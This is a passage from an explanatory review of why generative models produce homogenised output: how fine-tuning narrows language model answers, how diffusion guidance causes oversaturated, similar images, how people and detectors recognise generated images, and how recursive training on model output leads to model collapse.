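Fortier and colleagues also looked for the same favourite metaphors in three base models, with no fine-tuning. When given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models produced varied and often messy continuations, in which time could be a rubber band or a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening made the output much more uniform. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of cases, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The effect was again stronger for time than for some other topics. For nostalgia, the most common image made up only 16% to 31% of the output.

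A short list of example metaphors had a similar effect, but the result depended on the examples. After three well-known examples, 99% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. After three less conventional ones, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 different images. Examples from nature led to more images from nature.

So a base model's output distribution depends on the context, and it is narrow only in some contexts. This narrowing may be correct behaviour, since a text that begins with three clichés is likely to continue with a fourth. Recent pretraining data probably contain a good deal of chatbot output, which often opens with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." Fortier and colleagues suggest this as one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge than the other two models. They did not examine the pretraining data, so the source of the favoured outputs remains unknown.

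Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found the same dependence on context when they asked for random numbers. They wrote 100 openings, such as "drum roll... your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is", and drew 2,000 values after each. In base models, the most common numbers varied with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the distribution was nearly the same for every opening and closely resembled one of the base model's 100 distributions. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly moved more probability onto the numbers that were already common.

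Samanta and colleagues compare this to a crystal growing from a seed. However, they identified the seed afterwards by searching the 100 distributions for the closest match, and the best of 100 candidates is likely to be fairly close whatever the cause. The loss of sensitivity to the opening is better supported. It also fits Jang and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, which found that the failure to draw random values came from instruction training.

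### The one-word census at each stage

Parikh ran his census on the same kind of checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered all 96 prompts 20 times, and he scored its answers against those of the 105 models in the main study. A lower score means a more conventional model.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 bits | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
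| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 bits | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning brought by far the largest change. DPO and reinforcement learning added a little in the Olmo models and slightly reversed the change in Tülu.

The base scores are inflated, though, because a base model doesn't necessarily answer the question. After "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." it might continue with another exercise or a comment on the instructions. If the scoring program then extracts a stray word as the answer, and no other model gave that word, it scores about 9.7 bits. If a third of the base model's replies were like this, they would add more than three bits to its average. The drop from 5.88 to 2.44 therefore reflects both the model learning to answer the question and its answers becoming more conventional.

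To get around this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model assigned to about six of the most common answers in every category, which requires no sampled replies. The 32-billion-parameter base model gave the highest probability to the most common answer in 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the most common answer's share of the candidate answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%.

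This is the best evidence that base models already lean toward the answers that tuned models give. But the candidates were all answers that the 105 models often give, so the test can't detect a base model that would have preferred some other word.

"Serendipity" showed a different pattern. Parikh asked the 32-billion-parameter model to pick a word 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. Some of them show a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often, 21 times. Those examples may explain why the model started choosing the word, but Parikh has only a correlation.

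### Elias and the lighthouse

Models' repeated use of the same story elements is another habit that might be traced to their training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara", appeared in 88% of the stories.

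Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in published novels and in Olmo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, which suggests that they come from post-training. But they are still far rarer in those stories than in the output. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words. These make up 3% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% of those among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 11% of those in the reinforcement learning data.

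Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as tracing the pattern from end to end, but Hamilton and Mimno's own conclusion is more cautious. The eleven words include "baker" and "mayor", so many of the 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with Elias or a lighthouse. The study also couldn't show that these stories caused the habit, because that would require retraining the model without them. The words' frequency alone can't explain the habit, since over 96% of the post-training stories contain none of them.

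Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training is responsible. Many of the other stories are fan fiction with copyrighted characters, or contain adult material. If training teaches a model to avoid both, gentle stories about lighthouse keepers may be among the few kinds left. The preference data could help to test this, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred stories. If Elias is just as common in the rejected ones, the pairs do not directly train the model to favour him.

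Another possibility is that base models already favour the name Elias in the right context. It is rare in text as a whole but might be common in stories that follow a chatbot's greeting. Researchers could check this with Fortier and colleagues' method by having a base model write stories after "Sure! Happy to help."

### Which findings are compatible

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Parikh's probability test and the metaphor prompts show a base model's most likely answer when the context calls for one. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers vary under ordinary prompts. A base model can be more likely to name "oak" than any other tree and still produce varied output, because small changes in context lead to different continuations. Supervised fine-tuning removes much of this sensitivity to context, so the most likely answer appears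 nearly every time. The bias toward that answer can therefore come from pretraining even though most of the measured loss of variety occurs at fine-tuning.

The results that attribute the narrowing to preference training also fit if the models in those studies still had variety to lose after fine-tuning. Instruct still had variety at that stage, and DPO removed much of it, but Think no longer had variety to lose.

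Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety in the Think line, so it does not always preserve variety. It can also teach a model to produce images that the base model did not already tend to produce, as it did when the data contained enough copies of the sandwich metaphor. It is harder to judge Fortier and colleagues' view that changes after pretraining may not be enough to restore variety. Broader fine-tuning data restored 24% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, but DPO then removed 23%.

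## Why generated images look saturated and alike

Limited training data and training on people's preferences can narrow the output of both language models and image generators. Another cause is specific to image generators, most of which exaggerate the features the prompt calls for as they make a picture. This makes pictures clearer and more faithful to the prompt, but also less varied and often too colourful.

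### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Developers add noise to real images and train a network, the denoiser, to estimate the originals. Training minimises the squared error, so the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, many images are possible and their average is a blur. As the noise decreases, fewer images remain possible and the estimate becomes sharper. Each generation step moves the picture slightly toward the current estimate. With perfect estimates and small enough steps, the finished pictures would follow the distribution of the training images.

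Real denoisers are imperfect, and plain sampling often gives poor pictures. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the same pressure toward coverage that affects language models. Some samples resemble unusual images that are too rare in the training data for the model to draw well, and these samples look broken.

### What guidance does to the distribution

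The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. Developers leave out the prompt for a portion of the training, so the same network learns to denoise with and without one. At each sampling step the program makes both estimates and extrapolates from one through the other:

D_w = D₀ + w (D₁ − D₀)

D₀ is the estimate without the prompt, D₁ is the estimate with it, and w is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives plain sampling. At a weight of 5, the program moves five times as far from the general estimate as the prompt alone would take it. The formula corresponds to a new probability density:

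p_w(x) ∝ p₀(x) [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]^w

Here p₀ is the distribution of images in general, and p₁ is the distribution of images that match the prompt. The ratio p₁/p₀ is high for images that are much more common with the prompt than without it, and a large w makes the model more likely to generate them.

Suppose one number measures how green a picture is. It is normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 4 across images in general, and mean 1 and variance 1 across pictures of trees. The new density is also normal. The inverse of its variance is w − (w − 1)/4, and its mean is w divided by that inverse. When w is 5, the inverse is 4, so the variance is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the mean is 1.25. The guided trees are greener on average than real trees, and the standard deviation of their greenness is half as large. About 16% of real trees are less green than the average image, but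 only 0.6% of guided ones are.

Real guided sampling only approximates this density. As Karras and colleagues explain, the formula gives a separate density at each noise level, and these don't fit together as noisier versions of one final distribution. The program just pushes the sample toward higher density at every level, and the pushes add up. The greenness example is simple enough to solve exactly, assuming perfect denoisers, heavy initial noise and very small steps:

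| Guidance weight | Mean in the formula | Standard deviation in the formula | Mean after sampling | Standard deviation after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.06 |

In this example, sampling exaggerates the greenness and reduces the variety much more than the formula suggests. The numbers don't carry over to real generators, which have imperfect denoisers and many attributes, but Karras and colleagues saw similar effects. In a two-dimensional test, a guidance weight of 4 removed the broken samples but also whole branches of the distribution. As they raised the weight for a picture of an unusual palace, the palace gradually became an idealised one.

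### Why strong guidance makes colours too vivid

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced the excess colour to one part of the guidance step. An image is a long list of numbers, which can be centred so that zero is a middle grey. The change that guidance makes to this list has a part parallel to the current estimate and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part is a scaled copy of the picture itself. If k is its length relative to the estimate, adding it multiplies every value by

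1 + (w − 1) k

With k at 5%, a weight of 5 multiplies the values by 1.2 and a weight of 15 by 1.7. This makes bright areas brighter, dark areas darker and faint tints stronger. The part at right angles changes what the picture contains and produces most of the improvement in quality.

Sadat and colleagues therefore remove most of the parallel part. Their method, adaptive projected guidance, also limits the size of each change and pushes away from the direction of earlier changes. They compared it with ordinary guidance at the same weights. The table shows average saturation on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall measures variety, roughly as the share of real images that have a similar generated image. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images as a whole are from the real ones, so lower is better.

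| Model and weight | Saturation, ordinary → projected | Recall, ordinary → projected | FID, ordinary → projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 10.42 → 6.49 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 19.14 → 9.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 27.53 → 22.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 26.29 → 25.35 |

The quality of individual images, measured separately, hardly changed. The spread of colour values in 100 real photographs was closer to that of the projected images than that of the ordinary ones. But lower saturation isn't necessarily more realistic, and the comparison includes no average for real photographs.

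Oversaturation and lack of variety are partly separate problems, so correcting a generator's colours can still leave its images alike. In Stable Diffusion XL, saturation fell by more than a third while recall, a measure of variety, barely changed. In EDM2-S, putting the parallel part back raised saturation from 0.33 to 0.37 with little change in recall. Removing the limit on the size of each change instead lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.56 and hardly affected saturation.

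### Guiding with a weaker model

Autoguidance, a method from Karras and colleagues, steers away from the estimate of a smaller, less trained version of the same model instead of an estimate made without a prompt. Both models get the same prompt and tend to make mistakes in the same places, but the weaker one makes larger mistakes. Steering away from its estimate therefore corrects errors without pushing every image of a palace toward the most palace-like one.

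On ImageNet, the small model's FID was 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with ordinary guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance. The large model's scores were 1.91, 1.81 and 1.25. FID measures quality and variety together, and Karras and colleagues give no separate score for variety. Their evidence that autoguidance preserves variety comes from the two-dimensional test and from sample pictures, which show a wider range of compositions.

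The best weight for ordinary guidance in these tests was only 1.4 for the small model and 1.2 for the large one. Text-to-image models generally need much higher weights to follow a prompt well, so their users accept images that depart further from the distribution of real ones. Restricting guidance to a range of noise levels is a compromise that gave the small model an FID of 1.68, probably because guidance reduces variety most when the noise is heavy.

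Autoguidance doesn't remove the colour problem. In a 2026 test, *Representation Conditioning for Generation* reports that its images became over-saturated once the guidance weight passed about 2. The parallel part of the change made up 50% to 60% of its length. A version of Sadat and colleagues' projection raised the usable weight to between 2.5 and 3. Autoguidance also needs a suitable weaker model, which developers of large commercial generators rarely publish.

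Another method, CADS, increases variety by adding noise to the network's representation of the prompt. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) combines it with guidance that treats coarse shapes and fine detail separately, and the combination outperformed either method alone.

### Popular pictures and the "AI look"

Guidance can't explain every trait that a model's images share. *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* compares pixel-by-pixel averages of many images. In the average Midjourney image, the top third is blue around the edges, which fits the rule of thirds taught in beginner photography classes. The averages for real photographs and for Stable Diffusion don't have this pattern. Since Stable Diffusion also uses guidance, Midjourney's training data or later tuning is a more likely cause, although the company has published little about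 either.

Selecting training pictures by popularity can have the same effect. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of a web collection selected for high "aesthetic" quality. Goree points out that this standard comes from user ratings and favours one popular style of photography. If raters prefer vivid, polished pictures, preference training pushes the model further towards that style, much as typicality bias does for text. This explanation is plausible, but Goree compared existing images. A proper test would retrain a generator on ordinary snapshots.

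Some developers now treat the look as a fault to correct. In 2025, Black Forest Labs and Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an image model tuned to avoid the over-saturated "AI look". Its release suggests that training choices affect the style, but doesn't show how closely its images resemble photographs.

Correcting one feature can leave others in place. Faces made by three recent generators, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Image, scored no higher for attractiveness than photographs on Alvero and colleagues' automated measures, but human raters found the faces from all three more attractive than the photographs. Someone relying on an automated score could therefore wrongly conclude that a newer generator no longer makes people look more attractive.

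Midjourney can also produce almost the same picture for unrelated prompts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, call these pictures "default images". One is a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, which Midjourney can produce from "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers. The researchers found ten default images by hand, then grouped over 750,000 Midjourney images by visual similarity and looked for groups with very different prompts. This confirmed that ordinary users get default images too.

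Guidance alone wouldn't make Midjourney produce similar images for words it doesn't recognize. If a word means nothing to the model, its estimates with and without the prompt should be nearly equal, so guidance should have very little effect. A model that matched its training data would then sample from the full range of those images, and the results would vary enormously. Simonen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on generic visual patterns, but they couldn't inspect Midjourney's network to check. They add that most users rarely see these default images, because one familiar term in a long prompt is enough to produce something different.

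### Faces that seem more human than real ones

Psychologists often describe faces as points in a space, with the average face at the centre and distinctive faces further out. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) predicted that generated faces would lie closer to the centre than real ones. They used 100 White faces made by StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, and 100 photographs of White people matched to them for features such as sex, posture and expression.

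In the first experiment, 124 White American adults each judged 50 generated and 50 real faces. They judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. The three faces most often judged human were all generated.

In the second experiment, 610 adults each rated real and generated faces on one of 14 attributes, without knowing that any were generated. They rated the generated faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. These ratings are more direct evidence than the mistaken judgements that generated faces are close to a prototype, because they compare the faces themselves.

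Miller and colleagues then used the ratings to explain the first group's errors. The generated faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and people took all three qualities as signs of a real person. They correctly treated high attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a generated face, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the misleading signs. They didn't use averageness, which would have helped. A classifier given all 14 ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so the visible differences were large and people were misreading them.

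The tendency to judge generated faces human more often than real ones may be limited to White faces. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid and found the effect again for White faces. Participants judged 69.5% of the generated White faces human, compared with 52.2% of the real ones. For other faces, the rates were 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for real ones. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which may have made its White faces especially convincing, but nobody retrained it on a balanced set to test this.

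StyleGAN2 makes faces without a prompt or classifier-free guidance, so guidance can't be why its faces are too average. A more likely reason is that GANs produce images with limited variety. These results also don't show how people judge faces from current generators, which make different mistakes.

### From malformed teeth to excessive polish

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people in 2024. The main part of the experiment used 149 photographs and 450 Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion pictures that the researchers chose for realism from over 3,000. After the researchers removed the easiest images, people correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures but mistook 26% of the photographs for generated ones.

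People correctly identified 72% of generated pictures when they saw them for one second and 82% when they had 20 seconds. Longer viewing helped most with objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings. A waxy or cinematic style was easier to notice at a glance. People mentioned anatomy in 61% of their written comments and style, the second most common topic, in 30%.

The researchers made the test harder by selecting which pictures to include. For 39 of the pictures, they reran the prompt at least 11 times and kept every result. The originals were harder to recognise than 84% of these unselected results. The accuracy a study reports thus depends on how carefully someone chose the pictures, as well as on the generator.

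*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared five face generators. Annotators listed the visible faults in 100 images from each generator, and 524 participants each took a test on one generator. The table gives their accuracy on single images, where guessing would score 50%. The first accuracy column averages everyone who saw that generator, and the second includes only those trained on its particular faults.

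| Generator | Year | Malformed teeth | Overly perfect style | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 1–20% of images | none | 57% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 20–50% | none | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 20–50% | none | 72% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | none | over 50% | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5's image tool | 2025 | none | over 50% | 78% | 94% |

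The newer generators no longer made mistakes with teeth, but most of their faces looked too perfect. People recognised them as generated more easily than the old GAN faces. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the polished style, which affects the whole picture and so is easier to notice than a small local error.

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. The test before training used only ten single images per generator, probably half of them real, though a separate test with pairs of images gave nearly the same order. All the photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to develop StyleGAN2, so StyleGAN2's faces share their framing and style. Faces made from a text prompt may stand out just because they look like a different kind of portrait.

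Other recent results on portraits also point to style. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were right about 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o images and 88.9% of Imagen 3 images. About 69% reported using a painting-like look as a clue, and 65% reported using texture. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) raises the possibility that people learn new clues as they see more generated pictures, which may partly explain the high accuracy.

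The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025, and cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. That conclusion covers text and voices as well as images. Even if the most convincing images someone can make are now harder to detect, a plain request for a portrait may still return an obviously polished one.

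### Traces that people can't see

Generated images also contain regularities too fine for people to notice. Many generators enlarge a small internal representation into the full picture, which can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. Frequency plots reproduced by Goree show that Midjourney images have less fine texture than photographs, and that this texture is concentrated at particular frequencies. These regularities can remain after the colours and composition become realistic.

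Automated detectors can pick out generated video that people can't tell from real footage. In *DF26* (2026), people called 25.2% of clips from LTX 2.3 fake, about as often as they called real clips fake (24.0%). LTX 2.3 continues from a real first frame, which supplies natural colours and composition and so removes the usual clues. Three automated detectors still ranked a generated clip as more suspicious than a real one about 80% to 84% of the time, where chance is 50%.

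Detectors tend to fail on generators they haven't seen. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and paired them with as many real ones. Most of the 15 existing detectors it tested were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Several labelled almost every image real, and one of these, AIDE, recognised only 0.1% of the generated images.

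The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection. AIDE's overall accuracy rose from 49.7% to 87.1%, and that of a 2020 detector design from 52.8% to 84.8%. The new generators had therefore left traces, but different ones from those the detectors had originally learned. Ding and colleagues' detector, which measures texture, relationships between neighbouring pixels, differences between colour channels and the frequency spectrum, reached 88.5%. Without the colour-channel measurements it reached 83.0%, so colour can still help reveal a generated image that doesn't look too vivid.

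Part of this accuracy may come from how the researchers built the collection. They re-saved every image as a JPEG to make the files comparable, but web photographs have often been compressed before, and the earlier compression can leave its own traces. On two other collections, the detector was only 69.8% and 68.3% accurate. It wrongly flagged about 10% of real images as generated in its own collection, compared with 26% and 47% in the other two.

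Images from newer generators are often harder to detect, but not always. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports results for B-Free, an existing detector that was not retrained. Its accuracy was 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 98.5% on Midjourney v5 and 88.5% on Midjourney v6.1. It was 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5 but 72.1% on the later GPT-Image-2.

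GPT-Image-1.5 was among the easiest generators for Ding and colleagues' detector to identify. The detector had been trained on images from this generator and ranked nearly all of its images above real ones. Those images came from another benchmark with unusual prompts, which may have made them easier to recognise. Still, the contrast with B-Free suggests that a generator that is hard for one detector can be easy for another trained on its images.

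Many images relevant to fraud have no style to exaggerate. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes receipts, documents and screenshots made or altered with GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. It argues that these systems leave weaker texture traces than earlier ones, and that the useful evidence in documents is more often in letter strokes, broken lines and misaligned tables. An altered receipt may have such faults only around the changed amount.

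## What happens when models train on model output

Some model-generated text and images end up on the web, where developers collect training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that LAION-5B, a web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, contains images from several earlier generators. Developers also train on model output deliberately, because it is cheap and plentiful. If that output is less varied than human work, the next model's output may be less varied still, and may in turn help train another model. Researchers call this progressive decline "model collapse", though they disagree about what counts as a collapse.

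### Variance loss in the simplest case

Suppose the data are single numbers, such as the heights of trees, and follow a normal distribution. The model has only two parameters, a mean μ and a variance v. In each round, someone draws M numbers from the current model, fits a new model to them by maximum likelihood, and throws the numbers away. The fit sets the new mean m to the average of the sample and the new variance to

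v′ = (1/M) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

This is slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does. The sum can be rewritten as

Σ (xᵢ − m)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − M (m − μ)²

The first term on the right averages Mv. The second averages v, because the mean of M numbers has a variance of v/M. Therefore

E[v′] = v (M − 1)/M

With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it is left, or about 37%.

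Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the expected variance no longer falls, but individual runs still lose variance. If the variance is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 75% of the original variance. In the same way, random errors in the fit reduce the variance of a typical run by about 1% per round when M = 100. After 100 rounds, the median run retains about 36% of its variance with the corrected formula and 13% with maximum likelihood.

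*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one even when the estimates are unbiased. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) shows that biased estimates speed up this loss of variance.

### Why rare cases vanish first

When 37% of the variance is left, the standard deviation is 61% of its original value. If the mean hasn't moved, the share of trees more than one original standard deviation from it has fallen from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away has fallen from 0.27% to about 0.00007%, making these trees almost 4,000 times rarer.

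Categories can disappear completely. A sample of 1,000 pictures can easily miss a kind of tree that occurs once in a thousand, such as one growing out of a wall, but has only a 0.004% chance of missing a kind that occurs once in a hundred. If the sample misses a kind of tree, a model that matches the sample exactly will give that kind a probability of zero, and it can never return if each later model trains only on the previous one's output.

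If the process continues long enough, only one category is left. The chance that two random draws belong to different categories is multiplied, on average, by (M − 1)/M each round. Geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how gene variants disappear from small populations by chance.

Complete collapse would take a very long time with a realistic amount of data. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the research on collapse, points out that the number of training rounds needed grows with the size of the sample. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of complete collapse. But a large sample doesn't protect things that are rare within it. A phrase that occurs three times in the sample has about a 5% chance of being absent from the next one, however large both samples are.

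### Experiments that discard the old data

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. They then had the tuned model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training text. They trained the next model on this generated dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for several generations.

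Perplexity on real text rose, but the size of the increase is unclear. Shumailov and colleagues describe a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the first model's perplexity of 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in this experiment rose, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Performance declined only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

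Under recursive training, later models wrote more passages to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the training text with beam search, which probably contributed to the decline. Holtzman and colleagues had found that beam search produces far more predictable text than people write. Each new model therefore learned from text that was narrower than its predecessor's own distribution, so finite samples were not the only cause. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to check whether they explained the decline, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. Repetition is therefore an unlikely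 cause, but the test doesn't separate the effect of beam search from the effect of recursion.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the effect of such narrowing directly. They trained StyleGAN2 on faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits, then trained each new generation from scratch on the previous one's output. They controlled sampling with a parameter λ, where 1 meant plain sampling and lower values favoured quality over variety. For the diffusion model, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a guidance weight of 2 in the previous section's notation.

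With plain sampling, both quality and variety declined, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With λ below 1, the digits stayed legible, but each converged toward a single version. At λ = 0.7, the faces also had better quality than under plain sampling but lost variety faster.

For a normal distribution, sampling with λ multiplies the variance by λ in every round, just as lowering the temperature to λ would. At λ = 0.9, only 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds, even with unlimited samples. With plain sampling and M = 100, the same loss takes about 100 rounds. Commercial models use guidance, low temperatures and preference training, which are likely to narrow the output of their successors much faster than finite samples do.

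Fresh real data limit the loss. Suppose a share p of each round's training data is model output and the rest is new real data. If the samples are large and the mean doesn't change, the variance settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − pλ)

of its original value. With λ = 0.9, this is 91% when half the data are model output and 53% when nine tenths are. Alemohammad and colleagues also found that quality and variety stopped declining when every generation received enough new real data. A fixed set of real data only delayed the decline.

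### Keeping the original data

The web remains available after a model is trained on it, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new output to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When new output replaced the old data, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each round. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell for every model size and at both sampling temperatures tested.

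GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models. The results show whether later generations stay close to that original dataset, which may already have lacked much of the variety of human writing.

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts a number from d inputs. In each round, the latest model labels T examples, random noise with variance σ² is added to the labels, and a new model is fitted. After n rounds, the expected squared error is

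replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1)

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The factor in front is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. When new data replace the old, each round adds this same amount of error, so the first sum is n and grows without limit. When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the model only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error is at most about 64% above the first model's.

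Accumulation also gives later models more data, but that alone doesn't explain the result. If each round uses as much data as it would under accumulation but takes all of it from the latest model, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum still grows without limit, although very slowly.

The same three series describe the loss of variance in the tree-height example. Round i removes a fraction 1/M of the variance when data are replaced, 1/(Mi) when the replacement sets grow, and 1/(Mi²) when data accumulate. The table shows both results after 100 rounds, with M = 100 for the variance.

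| Training data in each round | Error relative to the first model | Expected variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output, fixed amount | 100 | 37% |
| Latest output, growing amount | 5.2 | 95% |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.6 | 98% |

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove that when data accumulates, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√M)/(π/√M) of its original value, which is 98% for M = 100 and 84% for M = 10. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and again found that replacing data caused a decline and accumulating it did not.

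Training on all the data takes more compute as the pool grows, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. The loss was higher than when models trained on the whole pool but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off. They found that a little synthetic data could improve a model when real data were scarce, but that any amount made it worse when real data were plentiful.

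Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of celebrities. The models' error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

### Why a small share can still do harm

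Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They too studied linear models, but trained them once on a mixture of real and synthetic data instead of over many rounds. With n examples, of which a share p is synthetic, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how much the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. Adding data reduces the first term but not the second, so if the synthetic share stays the same, the error eventually stops falling as the developer adds data.

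The formula has no threshold below which synthetic data are harmless. Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a harmful share, while *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes a figure of 0.1% to the same work. A smaller share lowers the floor. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 10% share sets the floor at 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples per input. A 1% share sets it at 0.0001, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples per input. A small share of poor data therefore matters mainly to a developer who has already removed most other sources of error.

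This result is compatible with the one for accumulation because the two rest on different assumptions about errors in synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis, synthetic labels are wrong only because the previous model had limited data, so the errors shrink as samples grow. Dohmatob and colleagues instead keep c² fixed as samples grow. They also count any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic, which would include badly labelled human data.

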